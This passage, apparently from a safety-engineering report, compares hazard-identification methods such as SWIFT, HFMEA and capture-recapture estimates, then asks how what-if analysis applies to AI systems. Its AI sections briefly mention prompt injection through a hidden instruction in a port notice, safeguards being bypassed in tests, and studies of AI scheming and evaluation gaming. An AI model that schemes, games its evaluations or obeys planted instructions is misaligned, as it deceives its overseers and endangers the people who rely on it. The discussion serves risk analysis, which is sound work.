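The two lists might differ because SWIFT and HFMEA direct attention to different things, or because the participants remembered the clinic differently. Potts and colleagues had only one group per method, so they could not separate these explanations. They would have needed at least two groups per method, but the service had only enough eligible staff for two groups in total.

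Research on FMEA suggests that the results depend a good deal on who does the analysis. According to Potts and colleagues, a 2009 study by Shebl and two co-authors had two groups apply FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways, but few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups rated the severity of those differently. Ashley and Armitage found in 2010 that severity ratings also depended on whether team members agreed on a score together or averaged their individual scores. Since two teams using the same method had so few risks in common, teams using different methods should not be expected to share many either.

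Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, interviewed 20 pharmacists and a nurse who led medicines work in British hospitals. The interviewees regarded FMEA as a structured but subjective process. The same researchers questioned the evidence for FMEA in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012). The reliability of FMEA, the method SWIFT did poorly against, is therefore doubtful.

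Potts and colleagues reply that a structured method should overcome such differences, so a result that changes with the participants counts against the method. This is a fair criticism of both techniques, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between them.

The study concludes that SWIFT appears less effective than HFMEA for analysing clinical processes, though useful in some circumstances or alongside another method. The unequal time given to the two groups weakens that conclusion. The HFMEA group worked for five and a half hours, excluding lunch, which was nearly three times as long as the SWIFT group, and found 18 per cent more risks. The SWIFT group found about 30 risks an hour and the HFMEA group about 13. However, the HFMEA group spent part of its time on scoring, and the comparison did not test whether the SWIFT group could have found the serious risks in a third or fourth hour.

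SWIFT took ten person-hours of participants' time, and HFMEA took 27.5. A clinic could therefore hold nearly three SWIFT workshops with different people in the participant time needed for one HFMEA. Because the results depend so much on who takes part, the three lists together might well be longer than the HFMEA list, but nobody has tested this.

The HFMEA was itself shortened, since the group did not have to map the process and skipped the later work on controls. Ward and colleagues cite published FMEAs that took 140 person-hours for chemotherapy on a children's cancer ward and over 250 for sterilising surgical instruments. A full HFMEA of the warfarin clinic would probably have found more but taken much more staff time.

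The same facilitators ran both workshops, so differences in their skill did not affect the comparison, but they had already heard the SWIFT group's answers when they met the HFMEA group. Potts and colleagues point out that any carryover would have made the lists more alike, so the true disagreement may be larger. The order may also have helped the HFMEA group, because its facilitators had already been through all seven steps once.

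### What the participants thought

All ten participants found their workshop easy to understand and thought that everyone had contributed. Nine complained of a lack of time, including all five in the HFMEA group, which had the longer workshop.

Potts and colleagues are inconsistent about whether SWIFT participants thought their workshop had identified hazards they didn't know about. They write in the text that only HFMEA participants thought so, but their table of answers shows that all five SWIFT participants did, compared with four of the five HFMEA participants.

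| Question | HFMEA: yes / no | SWIFT: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the workshop identify the most serious hazards? | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| Did it identify hazards you were not aware of before? | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| Has it changed your understanding of the risks in your work? | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 |

The error could be in either the text or the table. The table's answers about new hazards are identical to those about the most serious hazards, so someone may have copied the wrong figures into it. If the table is right, however, Potts and colleagues lose one of the arguments for their verdict on SWIFT, because they cite the participants' feedback as confirmation that HFMEA did better. Both the text and the table show HFMEA clearly ahead on the last question.

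Opinions like these are weak evidence. The SWIFT group unanimously believed that it had identified the most serious hazards, but its list had no full match for any of the HFMEA group's 12 worst. In a pilot by Ward and colleagues at a GP practice, which did not include SWIFT, three groups of staff studied repeat prescriptions using FMEA, fault tree analysis and SHERPA, a method for analysing human error. The groups gave these very different methods similar ratings for ease of use and realism. People seem to enjoy an organised discussion of their own work whatever the method, so Card and colleagues' finding that staff consider SWIFT easy and credible may not distinguish it from other methods.

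### SWIFT under ordinary conditions

Ward and colleagues evaluated their toolkit in five case studies. They used SWIFT in three of these, and time ran out in all three.

Staff in a mental health unit used SWIFT to examine how they admit patients and assess the danger each patient poses. They applied guidewords such as "too soon", "too late" and "wrong order" to a six-step map of the process. The method ran smoothly, but choosing which part of the process to study had taken 45 minutes, and the session ended before the group could rank the risks or discuss actions. Many of the risks came from other departments, whose staff were not at the session.

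Three surgeons considered their own path through the operating theatre, then concentrated on how they write up operations. They didn't finish in the four hours they had over two sessions, but they proposed that the whole team write the notes together. Staff at a bowel cancer screening centre also had four hours, which they used to study a new test before introducing it. They combined SWIFT with barrier analysis, which examines the protections against each hazard, and didn't finish either analysis.

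The other methods did no better. A group that studied hospital discharge had nine hours to try FMEA, fault tree analysis and a technique for estimating human error, and all three analyses were cursory. Ward and colleagues thought that four hours per person was probably the most that typical healthcare staff could spare. The warfarin SWIFT took only two hours to complete all seven steps because someone had already drawn the diagram and the facilitators asked for no recommendations. A clinic starting from scratch will probably need longer.

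Most of this evidence comes from one group of connected researchers. Card, Ward and Clarkson all contributed to the Cambridge-led project, as did five of the six people who wrote the 2014 comparison. They were frank about SWIFT's weaknesses, but no independent team has yet checked their results.

Research since 2015 has turned to a new method instead of repeating the comparison by Potts and colleagues. In *A novel approach to explore Safety-I and Safety-II perspectives*, MacKinnon, Pukk-Härenstam and colleagues (2021) joined structured what-if questions to the functional resonance analysis method, which describes work as linked functions and looks at how ordinary variations in them can combine. They used it with emergency simulations that staff carry out in their real workplace. The method is close to the function-based mapping that Potts and colleagues had recommended.

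## Can a finished study show that no serious hazard was missed?

The two groups at the warfarin clinic left out hazards that their own service already knew about, such as poor communication with GPs. The researchers noticed these omissions only because they had other evidence to compare the groups' lists with. Most organisations that carry out a SWIFT have only the log sheet, which records what the team thought of.

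### How a team decides that it has finished

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, a SWIFT ends when neither the checklists nor a final call for "anything else" brings up another question. A team can run out of questions without having found every serious hazard.

Running out of questions doesn't show that a team has found every hazard, because a tired, inexperienced or bored team also runs out. Some workshops end before the team has run out of questions. The warfarin SWIFT stopped after two hours because Potts and colleagues had fixed its length in advance to fit the day.

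Software testers have the same difficulty. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, and concludes that it is unclear what to believe about how many vulnerabilities remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may still be high when red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses in an AI model, finds none, because red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

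### What an auditor can check

The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that a what-if analysis has "no formal structure against which to audit", and its own log sheet for the fuel transfer shows the problem. An auditor could check whether the consequences in each row follow from the question, whether the safeguards exist, and whether anyone acted on the four recommendations. But the auditor couldn't tell which rows were missing, because there is no rule for which rows the sheet should contain. The sheet has no entries under maintenance, for example, and it would look the same whether the team discussed maintenance and found nothing or skipped the category.

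A HAZOP's grid lets an auditor confirm that the team completed the procedure, but not that it found every hazard, because a team can reach the right row and still dismiss a real cause as far-fetched. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) points out that every method of process hazard analysis, including HAZOP, depends on a team's subjective judgement about which events can happen and which are credible.

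A full grid can also make people overconfident. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) says that a "check the box" mentality persists even though accident investigations show that reviews miss hazards. Potts and colleagues worry that healthcare staff will treat a method's output as highly reliable just because the method is structured.

Even so, it is useful to be able to rule out skipped steps, and a SWIFT leader can partly do this with little extra work. The recorder can enter every category in the log sheet, including those that prompted no questions, and attach the checklists the team used. An auditor would then have far more to check in a study that followed DNV's ten checklists than in a hospital study with one page of guidewords.

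### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams study the same system separately, the overlap between their lists of hazards gives a rough idea of how much both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the method to literature searches to estimate how many relevant papers the searchers had missed.

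Caseley and colleagues explain the calculation for hazards with an invented example. Team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists, so team B found 75 per cent of team A's hazards. If team B was equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 30 are 75 per cent of the total, so the total is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. Together the teams found 20 + 30 − 15 = 35, which leaves about five that neither found.

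In general, if the teams find n1 and n2 hazards and m of them are the same, the estimated total is n1 × n2 ÷ m. This formula breaks down when the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero, and it can be biased when the numbers are small. The statistician D. G. Chapman published a corrected version in 1951:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Potts and colleagues used Chapman's formula for their estimate of the risks at the warfarin clinic, with the SWIFT group's 61 risks as n1 and the HFMEA group's 72 as n2. To find m, they counted each partial match as half. Counting from the SWIFT list gives 17 full matches and 11 partial ones, or 22.5. Counting from the HFMEA list gives 16 and 14, or 23. The midpoint, 22.75, reproduces their published estimate:

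N = (62 × 73) ÷ 23.75 − 1 = 4,526 ÷ 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190

Together the two groups found about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 22.75), or 58 per cent of the estimated total. By the same estimate, the SWIFT group found 32 per cent, and both groups missed about 80 risks.

### How much the estimate can move

The figure of 190 depends heavily on counting a partial match as half a match. Potts and colleagues published only the estimate in the middle row of the table below. The other estimates are recalculations from their counts with the same formula.

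| How a partial match counts | Shared risks (m) | Estimated total | Found by either group | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.5 | 258 | 117 | 45% |
| As half a match | 22.75 | 190 | 110 | 58% |
| As a full match | 29 | 150 | 104 | 69% |

One more full match would lower the middle estimate by about eight. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately on which risks matched, so another pair could easily have reached a noticeably different total.

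Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare lists of patients. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) considered lists of people with diabetes in which wrong or mistyped details hide some of the matches. They treated each hidden match like a lost tag in a fish-tagging study, and worked out ways to estimate the error rate along with the number of patients. Hazards are harder to match than patients, because people can disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard.

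Chance adds more uncertainty. Potts and colleagues calculated that the HFMEA group had found 37 per cent of the SWIFT group's risks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 26 to 49 per cent. If the HFMEA group's 72 risks were between 26 and 49 per cent of all the risks, the total would be between about 147 and 277.

### Why the clinic probably has more risks than the formula suggests

Capture-recapture works properly only if the two teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither condition held at the clinic.

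| Condition | Effect on the overlap | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The same facilitators led both workshops | Larger | Too low |
| Both groups worked from the same diagram | Larger | Too low |
| Some hazards are obvious to everyone | Larger | Too low |
| SWIFT and HFMEA direct attention to different hazards | Smaller | Too high |
| The researchers fail to recognise a match | Smaller | Too high |
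| A hazard lies outside the diagram | None | The formula leaves it out |

The last row matters most here because the clinic's most serious risks probably lay outside the diagram, so even a perfect estimate of the risks inside it would not have included them.

For the blood test, the two lists were nearly the same, and Chapman's formula gives a total of about six risks. A manager who relied on that estimate would conclude that the groups had found almost everything, but both lists left out hygiene and needle safety. The groups agreed because they had noticed the same obvious failures and missed the same less obvious ones.

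El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect by simulating software inspections, in which people read through code to find defects. They gave each simulated document 30 defects, varied the difficulty of the defects and the skill of the two inspectors, and ran 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations. Because they knew the true number of defects, they could see how far off each estimate was. The table shows how Chapman's formula performed in three of the combinations. In all three, each inspector has a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one.

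| Defects in the document | Found by the two inspectors, on average | True share found | Typical estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 28 | 92% | 30 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 20 | 67% | 22 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 12 | 41% | 14 |

In the last row, the inspectors would believe they had found 12 of 14 defects when they had found 12 of 30. If their company required a second inspection whenever the first found less than 57 per cent of the defects, the average El-Emam and Laitenberger give for real inspections, they should inspect again. The estimate led to that decision in only 2 per cent of the simulated inspections.

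Chapman's formula was still the best of the six they tested for two inspectors, and using it was usually better than never inspecting again. But they found its decisions "not fully satisfying" because the decisions were often right less than 70 per cent of the time. The formula worked best when both inspectors found a moderate number of the same defects and the defects did not vary much in how hard they were to find.

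The formula also gives a trivial hazard and a fatal one the same weight. In the warfarin study, the SWIFT group found 37 per cent of the risks that the HFMEA group had decided not to analyse further, counting partial matches as half. It found 32 per cent of the lower-rated risks that the HFMEA group wanted to pursue, and 21 per cent of the 12 red-rated ones. These groups of risks are small, so the pattern may be due to chance. If serious hazards are harder to find, the two workshops together found less than 58 per cent of them.

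### Comparing lists in defence and software

Caseley and colleagues tried capture-recapture on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept its own hazard log. Independent safety auditors compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
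|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Halfway, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End, without the extras | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

By the end, the contractors appeared to have missed only one hazard between them. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is plausible, but a different auditor made each comparison, and the second may have been more willing to call two entries a match. Both contractors also worked from the same requirements and safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same hazards.

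The comparison was more useful for the hazards that did not match. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. The ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions. The auditors also compared severity ratings for the 35 shared hazards. The contractors agreed on 23, but for two others one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Real differences between the designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the disagreements. A hazard can therefore appear on both lists without both contractors recognizing it as serious.

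In the Process Improvement Institute's comparison of HAZOP teams, each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios the other found. If the teams were independent, the formula would imply that together they had found more than 99 per cent of such scenarios. But the firm also reports that some spectacular accidents happened because people at a site did not understand which chemical reactions could occur, and two teams from the same site could share that gap.

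Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, say its purpose is to base that decision on more objective information by predicting how many defects remain. However, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes extreme under- and overestimates as a known weakness that can waste effort or let defects through. Security researchers have trouble applying the method to fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because two runs of a fuzzer are not independent samples.

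*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two other ways to test how well people find faults. A review team can leave the faults it finds in place and see whether a second team finds them, or managers can plant faults and count how many the testers catch. A SWIFT leader could adapt the second idea by leaving a known safeguard, such as the fuel tank's vent, off a practice drawing. The leader would have good reason to distrust the other results of a team that failed to notice, but would learn less from a team that did, because a planted fault is probably easier to spot than a hazard nobody has thought of.

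### What a safety case may claim

A SWIFT can support a claim about who searched for hazards, what questions they asked, which version of the system they examined, and what boundary they set. For the fuel transfer, the safety case could say that a marine engineer, a captain and two deck officers went through all nine of the ministry's categories, using the current drawings and a stated checklist. It should add that they considered the hose, the pump and both ships' tanks, but not the delivery of fuel to the tanker in port.

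| Claim in the safety case | Does the SWIFT record support it? |
|---|---|
| The team considered a burst hose | Yes, if the log sheet has a row for it |
| The crew can stop a spill quickly enough | Only as the team's opinion; a timed drill would be better evidence |
| The team considered maintenance | Only if the recorder noted the category, even when it was empty |
| The team missed no serious hazard | No |

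The claim should state the study's boundary, because a reader may otherwise assume that the study covered everything. The Danish researcher Taylor argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which "remain uninvestigated". A safety case should therefore list the subjects that the team set aside. If the HFMEA group at the clinic had done this, patient understanding would have stayed on record as an open question, and someone might have returned to it.

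The authorities required BAE Systems to demonstrate that it had identified all the hazards of its test facility. No workshop could meet that demand if it were taken literally. In practice, a regulator can only judge whether the company searched thoroughly enough for the danger involved. Potts and colleagues call it an "open question how much risk analysis is enough".

A safety case can depend less on a complete list if some safeguards work whatever the cause. A bund around the petrol tank contains a spill from corrosion, a collision or a fault nobody predicted. The team still has to think of a spill, but not of every way one could start.

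### Strengthening the claim

The most direct check for missed hazards is a second team. At the clinic, the second workshop added about 49 risks to the first group's 61. The second team should have its own leader and draw its own diagram, since two teams with the same diagram will leave out the same things. If the organisation can't afford a second workshop, but members write their questions silently before they talk, the leader can compare the lists of two people who do the same job. Comparing an engineer's list with a captain's would be less useful, because their lists should differ.

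A different method helps most if it also starts from different information, which did not happen at the clinic. A HAZOP of the pipework or an interview study would miss different hazards. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods that look ahead and several that examine past events, and combining the results.

Past incidents can also test a study. The safety manager checks whether the log sheet has a row that would have warned of each incident. If 14 of 20 incidents have one, the team covered 70 per cent of them. The test is worthless, however, if the leader used the same incidents to write the checklist. The manager could give the leader half of the reports to prepare with and keep the other half for the test. New systems have no incidents of their own, and Caseley and colleagues point out that even by the time a system is retired, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard.

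The hazard log should stay open once the system is running. Caseley and colleagues reproduce a chart by Watt that tracks hazards on a project from discovery to closure. If staff keep adding serious hazards at a steady rate after the study, the team missed many. If the additions stop, the log may be nearly complete, or people may have stopped reporting.

Changes to the system reduce the value of an earlier study. *Vulnerability Forecasting* notes that an estimate of the remaining faults may be of little use if programmers change the code quickly and add new faults. Physical systems usually change more slowly, but one new part can affect many answers. If the tanker's owner fits a pump that delivers 1,000 litres a minute instead of 500, an empty receiving tank fills in 20 minutes instead of 40. The team then has to reconsider every row where it assumed the crew would have time to react.

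## Does what-if questioning suit AI systems that have no fixed design decomposition?

When the tanker's owner fits a faster pump, the SWIFT team can use the drawing to work out which answers in its log sheet have changed. But if the shipping company uses a language model to draft voyage plans, and the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the team has no drawing it can use to work out which answers still hold.

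In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, ask how their discipline can cope with AI that they believe established methods cannot assess. Voyage planning is one of their examples of general-purpose AI adapted for a particular job.

### What a neural network lacks

The fuel transfer has a design decomposition. An engineer chose the pump to move fuel, the hose to carry it and the valves to stop it. Anyone who understands pumps can tell from the drawing that the pump will overheat if someone closes the valve after it.

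A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, is a long series of calculations arranged in layers. Numbers called weights determine what each layer does to its input. Developers choose the number of layers and the training data, and a training program then gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody assigns a layer a function, such as checking the depth of water, so the network has no design intent for any part and no drawing from which an engineer could work out its behaviour. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) makes the similar point that AI systems derive their behaviour implicitly from large amounts of data, which makes them hard to evaluate directly.

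The problem remains even though the developer can print out every weight. Some researchers study trained networks to find out what their parts do, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a proposal to use such findings in safety cases. But these functions are discovered after training, not assigned beforehand by an engineer, so the researcher can't be sure that a part does nothing else.

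A network as a whole can have a design intent. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that lists objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. HAZOP guidewords are hard to apply to such aims, because "more than benefiting humanity" lacks the clear meaning of "more than 500 litres a minute". McDermid and colleagues explain that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is tight enough to say exactly what the system is deviating from. Engineers have adapted HAZOP to the parts of self-driving cars that recognise objects, where the purpose is narrow. Extending HAZOP to general-purpose AI still needs research.

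### What a team can still divide

Most of the system around a network does have known parts. The table uses the voyage planner as an example. Pre-training is the first, broad stage of training, and fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose.

| What the team can divide | Parts | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Data collection, pre-training, fine-tuning, testing, release | What if the fine-tuning examples all come from smaller ships? |
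| Surrounding software | Chart database, input filter, output check | What if the database supplies last year's chart? |
| Tools and permissions | Weather feed, email, autopilot | What if the model can change course without approval? |
| Users | Captain, officers, shore office | What if an officer approves the plan without reading it? |
| Tasks | Choosing a route, estimating fuel, replanning | What if a storm arrives halfway through replanning? |
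| Organisations | Model developer, software supplier, ship operator | What if the developer changes the model without telling the operator? |

People designed or chose nearly all of these parts, so someone can say what each is for. The team can draw the network as a single box among them.

Hospitals offer a more formal way to divide the use of a technology instead of its insides. Habli, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Piloting of a Software Tool*, point out that aviation and nuclear power have well-defined procedures and boundaries, while healthcare often doesn't. They built a tool for analysing hospital software and tried it on electronic prescribing in three hospitals. The user draws the steps of care as a flow chart and links them to places and to functions of the software. A general hazard, such as a wrong dose, then becomes a specific one:

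Hazard instance = hazard type × clinical setting × clinical step × system function

One example is an obstetrician on a maternity ward prescribing a wrong dose. With five hazard types, four settings, six steps and three functions, a team would have up to 360 combinations. Many would make no sense, as in a HAZOP, but an auditor could check them all.

Habli and colleagues also insist that a hazard should describe what could happen to the patient. They class a power failure as a cause of hazards and a wrong prescription as a hazard, which it already was when doctors wrote on paper. By the same reasoning, ships could run aground long before anyone used AI to plan voyages, so officers can list a voyage's hazards without knowing anything about the AI model's weights. Identifying hazards consistently was still difficult in Habli and colleagues' trial.

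This approach depends on knowing where people will use the system. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a car-maker might fit at the rear axle and both front wheels, or only at the rear. One of them advised on the project, and they found it harder to analyse every possible arrangement than one actual design. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, too many for its developer to list, but the shipping company can list its own. The company is therefore better placed than the developer to run a SWIFT on voyage planning, although it knows less about the model.

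### The case for SWIFT

A SWIFT team can treat a whole activity as one section, which suits a system whose hazards depend on its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues consider the same humanoid robot in two places. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. A team would find these hazards by asking about the care home and the factory, not about the robot's network.

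SWIFT doesn't need parameters such as flow or pressure either. Its guide words, such as "wrong person", "wrong time" and "wrong amount", apply to text as easily as to medicine. A voyage plan can go to the wrong ship, arrive after the ship has left, or allow too little fuel.

A third advantage is that a SWIFT can begin with a sketch. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), complains that traditional hazard analysis requires a fairly detailed schematic, so analysts begin after much of the design work is done, when changes are expensive and there is pressure not to find serious problems. Her examples include HAZOP and fault trees but not SWIFT, and much of this criticism does not apply to it.

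Starting early is especially useful for AI because developers can't test a model before it exists. Feakins and colleagues criticise published safety cases for advanced AI because most concentrate on tests around the time of release. They want developers to justify earlier decisions too, such as what to leave out of the training data so that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. A SWIFT team could ask about those data before training starts.

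The questions can also cover people and organisations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that many leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to what the model can access and where people use it. Leveson uses the Texas City refinery explosion to show how much such a narrow view can miss. Few of its causes were random equipment failures. Others were postponed maintenance, inadequate procedures, and trailers placed too close to the plant. DNV's categories would lead a team towards some of these subjects, though the warfarin workshops showed that a team can still overlook problems between organisations.

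A SWIFT takes little time to repeat. A monthly workshop as short as the warfarin clinic's would take 120 person-hours a year. McDermid and colleagues nevertheless consider safety analysis by hand "intractable" because general-purpose AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. A shipping company with one voyage planner could keep up with the changes, but a developer with thousands of customers could not hold regular workshops for each of them.

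Repeating the study may also be less efficient for an AI system than for a plant. A new version of a model may behave differently even on tasks that its developers didn't mean to change, so the team would have to reconsider every row that relied on the old model's behaviour.

### How much SWIFT still needs to know

SWIFT still needs some decomposition, since the full procedure that DNV teaches relies on sections, design intents and the same documents as a HAZOP. The petrol team had only a sketch, but it knew a good deal that the sketch did not show, such as that petrol burns, hoses burst, and cast-iron pumps can crack in cold weather. Every component was of a familiar kind, so the sketch only had to show which ones were present and how they fitted together.

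A sketch of the voyage planner would include a box labelled "language model" between the chart database and the ship's officers. The team could ask good questions about the database and the officers, but they could infer much less about behaviour from the label "language model" than from the label "pump". For example, they couldn't tell from the label which depth the model will use if two charts disagree.

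For unusual equipment, the standard remedies are to study smaller sections or use a HAZOP, but neither helps much here. The leader can divide the surrounding software more finely, but can't divide the network into smaller sections with known purposes. A HAZOP needs such sections, so it can't be applied inside the network either.

### Posing a question and answering it

Most of the advantages described above help a SWIFT team ask questions. Answering them is harder when the system is an AI, because the team has to predict how it will respond.

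Suppose the question is what happens if a port notice contains a hidden instruction to use a closed channel. The model might ignore the instruction, follow it, or follow one wording and ignore another. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of advanced AI depend on context, prompting and connected tools. They include SWIFT among the methods they review, and warn that advanced AI can strain techniques built for "bounded, deterministic systems". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, so a correct prediction about one occasion may not hold for the next.

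But many questions about an AI system don't require anyone to predict the model's behaviour. To answer "What if the model plans a route through shallow water?", a ship's crew can assume the mistake and work out what might follow. An officer might notice, a depth alarm might sound, or the ship might run aground. The crew can discuss this as confidently as they would a burst hose. However, neither they nor the developer can reliably answer "Would the model plan such a route if the chart were out of date?" without trying it.

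| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| What happens if the route is too shallow and nobody checks it? | The ship's officers |
| What happens if the plan arrives an hour late? | The officers and the shore office |
| What happens if the satellite link fails during replanning? | The software supplier's documents |
| Which depth does the model use if two charts disagree? | A test |
| Does the model follow an instruction hidden in a port notice? | A test, for the wordings tried |
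| What would a much more capable model do with control of the autopilot? | Nobody can say yet |

The team can therefore do much of the analysis by assuming that the model could make any mistake the guidewords suggest, and then checking the safeguards. But this assumption doesn't show how likely each mistake is. A team that treats every mistake as equally likely can't easily rank its recommendations, and may ask for protection against so many mistakes that managers ignore the list.

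The team must also be able to judge the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that evidence for the effectiveness of AI controls is severely limited, since many are new and some have no sustained record of real use. McDermid and colleagues add that a second AI model may be a poor guard for the first. The two models may share weaknesses if developers trained them on the same data or adapted them from the same model. A depth alarm is better in this respect, because it measures the water under the ship whatever the model has planned.

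### Turning a question into an experiment

When a team can't answer a what-if question, it can pass the question to someone who will test the system instead of guessing. McDermid and colleagues propose tools for experiments that inject simulated deviations into models. They also suggest using general-purpose AI to search for deviations, which might make the work manageable on a large scale.

For the voyage planner, a tester could prepare 300 planning tasks in which one chart shows the wrong depth, and count the unsafe routes. If there are none, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate, p, that is reasonably consistent with n successful trials comes from this equation, which uses the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

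(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 300 trials, p is about 1 per cent, so the company could still get about ten unsafe plans in 1,000 real voyages with faulty charts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million successful trials.

One in a million is a realistic example rate. McDermid and colleagues say that traditional safety targets may be one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, or fewer. In tests of AI models, people have got past the safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing the context. For example, an unsafe draft that the captain always catches does far less harm than an unsafe course sent straight to the autopilot.

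Experiments can also measure how well a safeguard works. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Additional training reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and these figures are much more useful for that decision than a note that the model "has had safety training".

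Estimating an AI model's failure rate from test results assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 300 trials on similar nautical charts are weak evidence of how a ship's AI model will behave in a storm. The model may also behave differently under test, and McDermid and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could learn to "game" its evaluation. Some experiments would be too dangerous to run, and others need a model that nobody has trained yet.

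Testing solves much of the problem of repetition, since a tester can run the same 300 tasks on every new version without reconvening the team. The team would then meet mainly to consider new uses, new tools and surprising results. Testers also need the team's questions, because an experienced captain might think to ask about a port notice in two languages, which a laboratory testing for weapons knowledge would have no reason to try.

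### Whose experience counts?

A SWIFT team relies on its members' experience, but some AI behaviour may appear only when models become more capable, so nobody has experience of it yet. The methods that ABS recommends for inexperienced teams, such as HAZOP and fault tree analysis, don't help because they need a fixed design decomposition, which these AI systems lack.

Past incidents are only a partial substitute. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over the most likely or most serious ones. They list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem.

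Even the scope can be hard to settle. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. One much-cited proposal for AI safety cases counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause harm on that scale. A SWIFT team would face the same question when agreeing at the start which losses matter, and a narrow answer would rule out many useful what-if questions.

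One partial reply is to combine different kinds of experience. For example, the team could include a captain, who knows what a bad route can do to a ship, and a red-teamer, who knows some of the ways models produce bad routes.

Teams can also turn what testers have learned into prompts. McDermid and colleagues suggest using test results to define "deviation classes", or general ways in which AI goes wrong. These include distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data, and reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. A team would have to ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

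A SWIFT leader could use these classes as guidewords. For the voyage planner, "distributional shift" might become "what if the ship enters a river, but all the training examples came from the open sea?" The leader can take further prompts for known problems from published catalogues, such as the AI Risk Repository or MITRE ATLAS, which lists methods of attacking AI systems.

### What Koessler and Schuett chose

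*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) contains the most direct published judgement on SWIFT for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The paper recommends methods that companies trying to build AGI could use to assess catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill millions of people.

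Koessler and Schuett began with the techniques in IEC 31010 and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. This produced more than 100. They excluded those that dealt only with business risks, neglected rare disasters, or concentrated on routine human tasks. They also excluded many that engineers had devised to assess the reliability of hardware. From the rest, they favoured techniques that could handle complex interactions, combine different viewpoints and clarify the future. They chose ten:

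| Recommendation | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies (organised lists of risks); the Delphi technique (a procedure for combining expert forecasts); risk matrices (grids of likelihood and severity) |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; the fishbone method; causal mapping (diagrams of causes and consequences); bow tie analysis (a diagram of an event's causes, consequences and controls) |
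| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (estimates of how events affect one another's likelihood); STPA; checklists |

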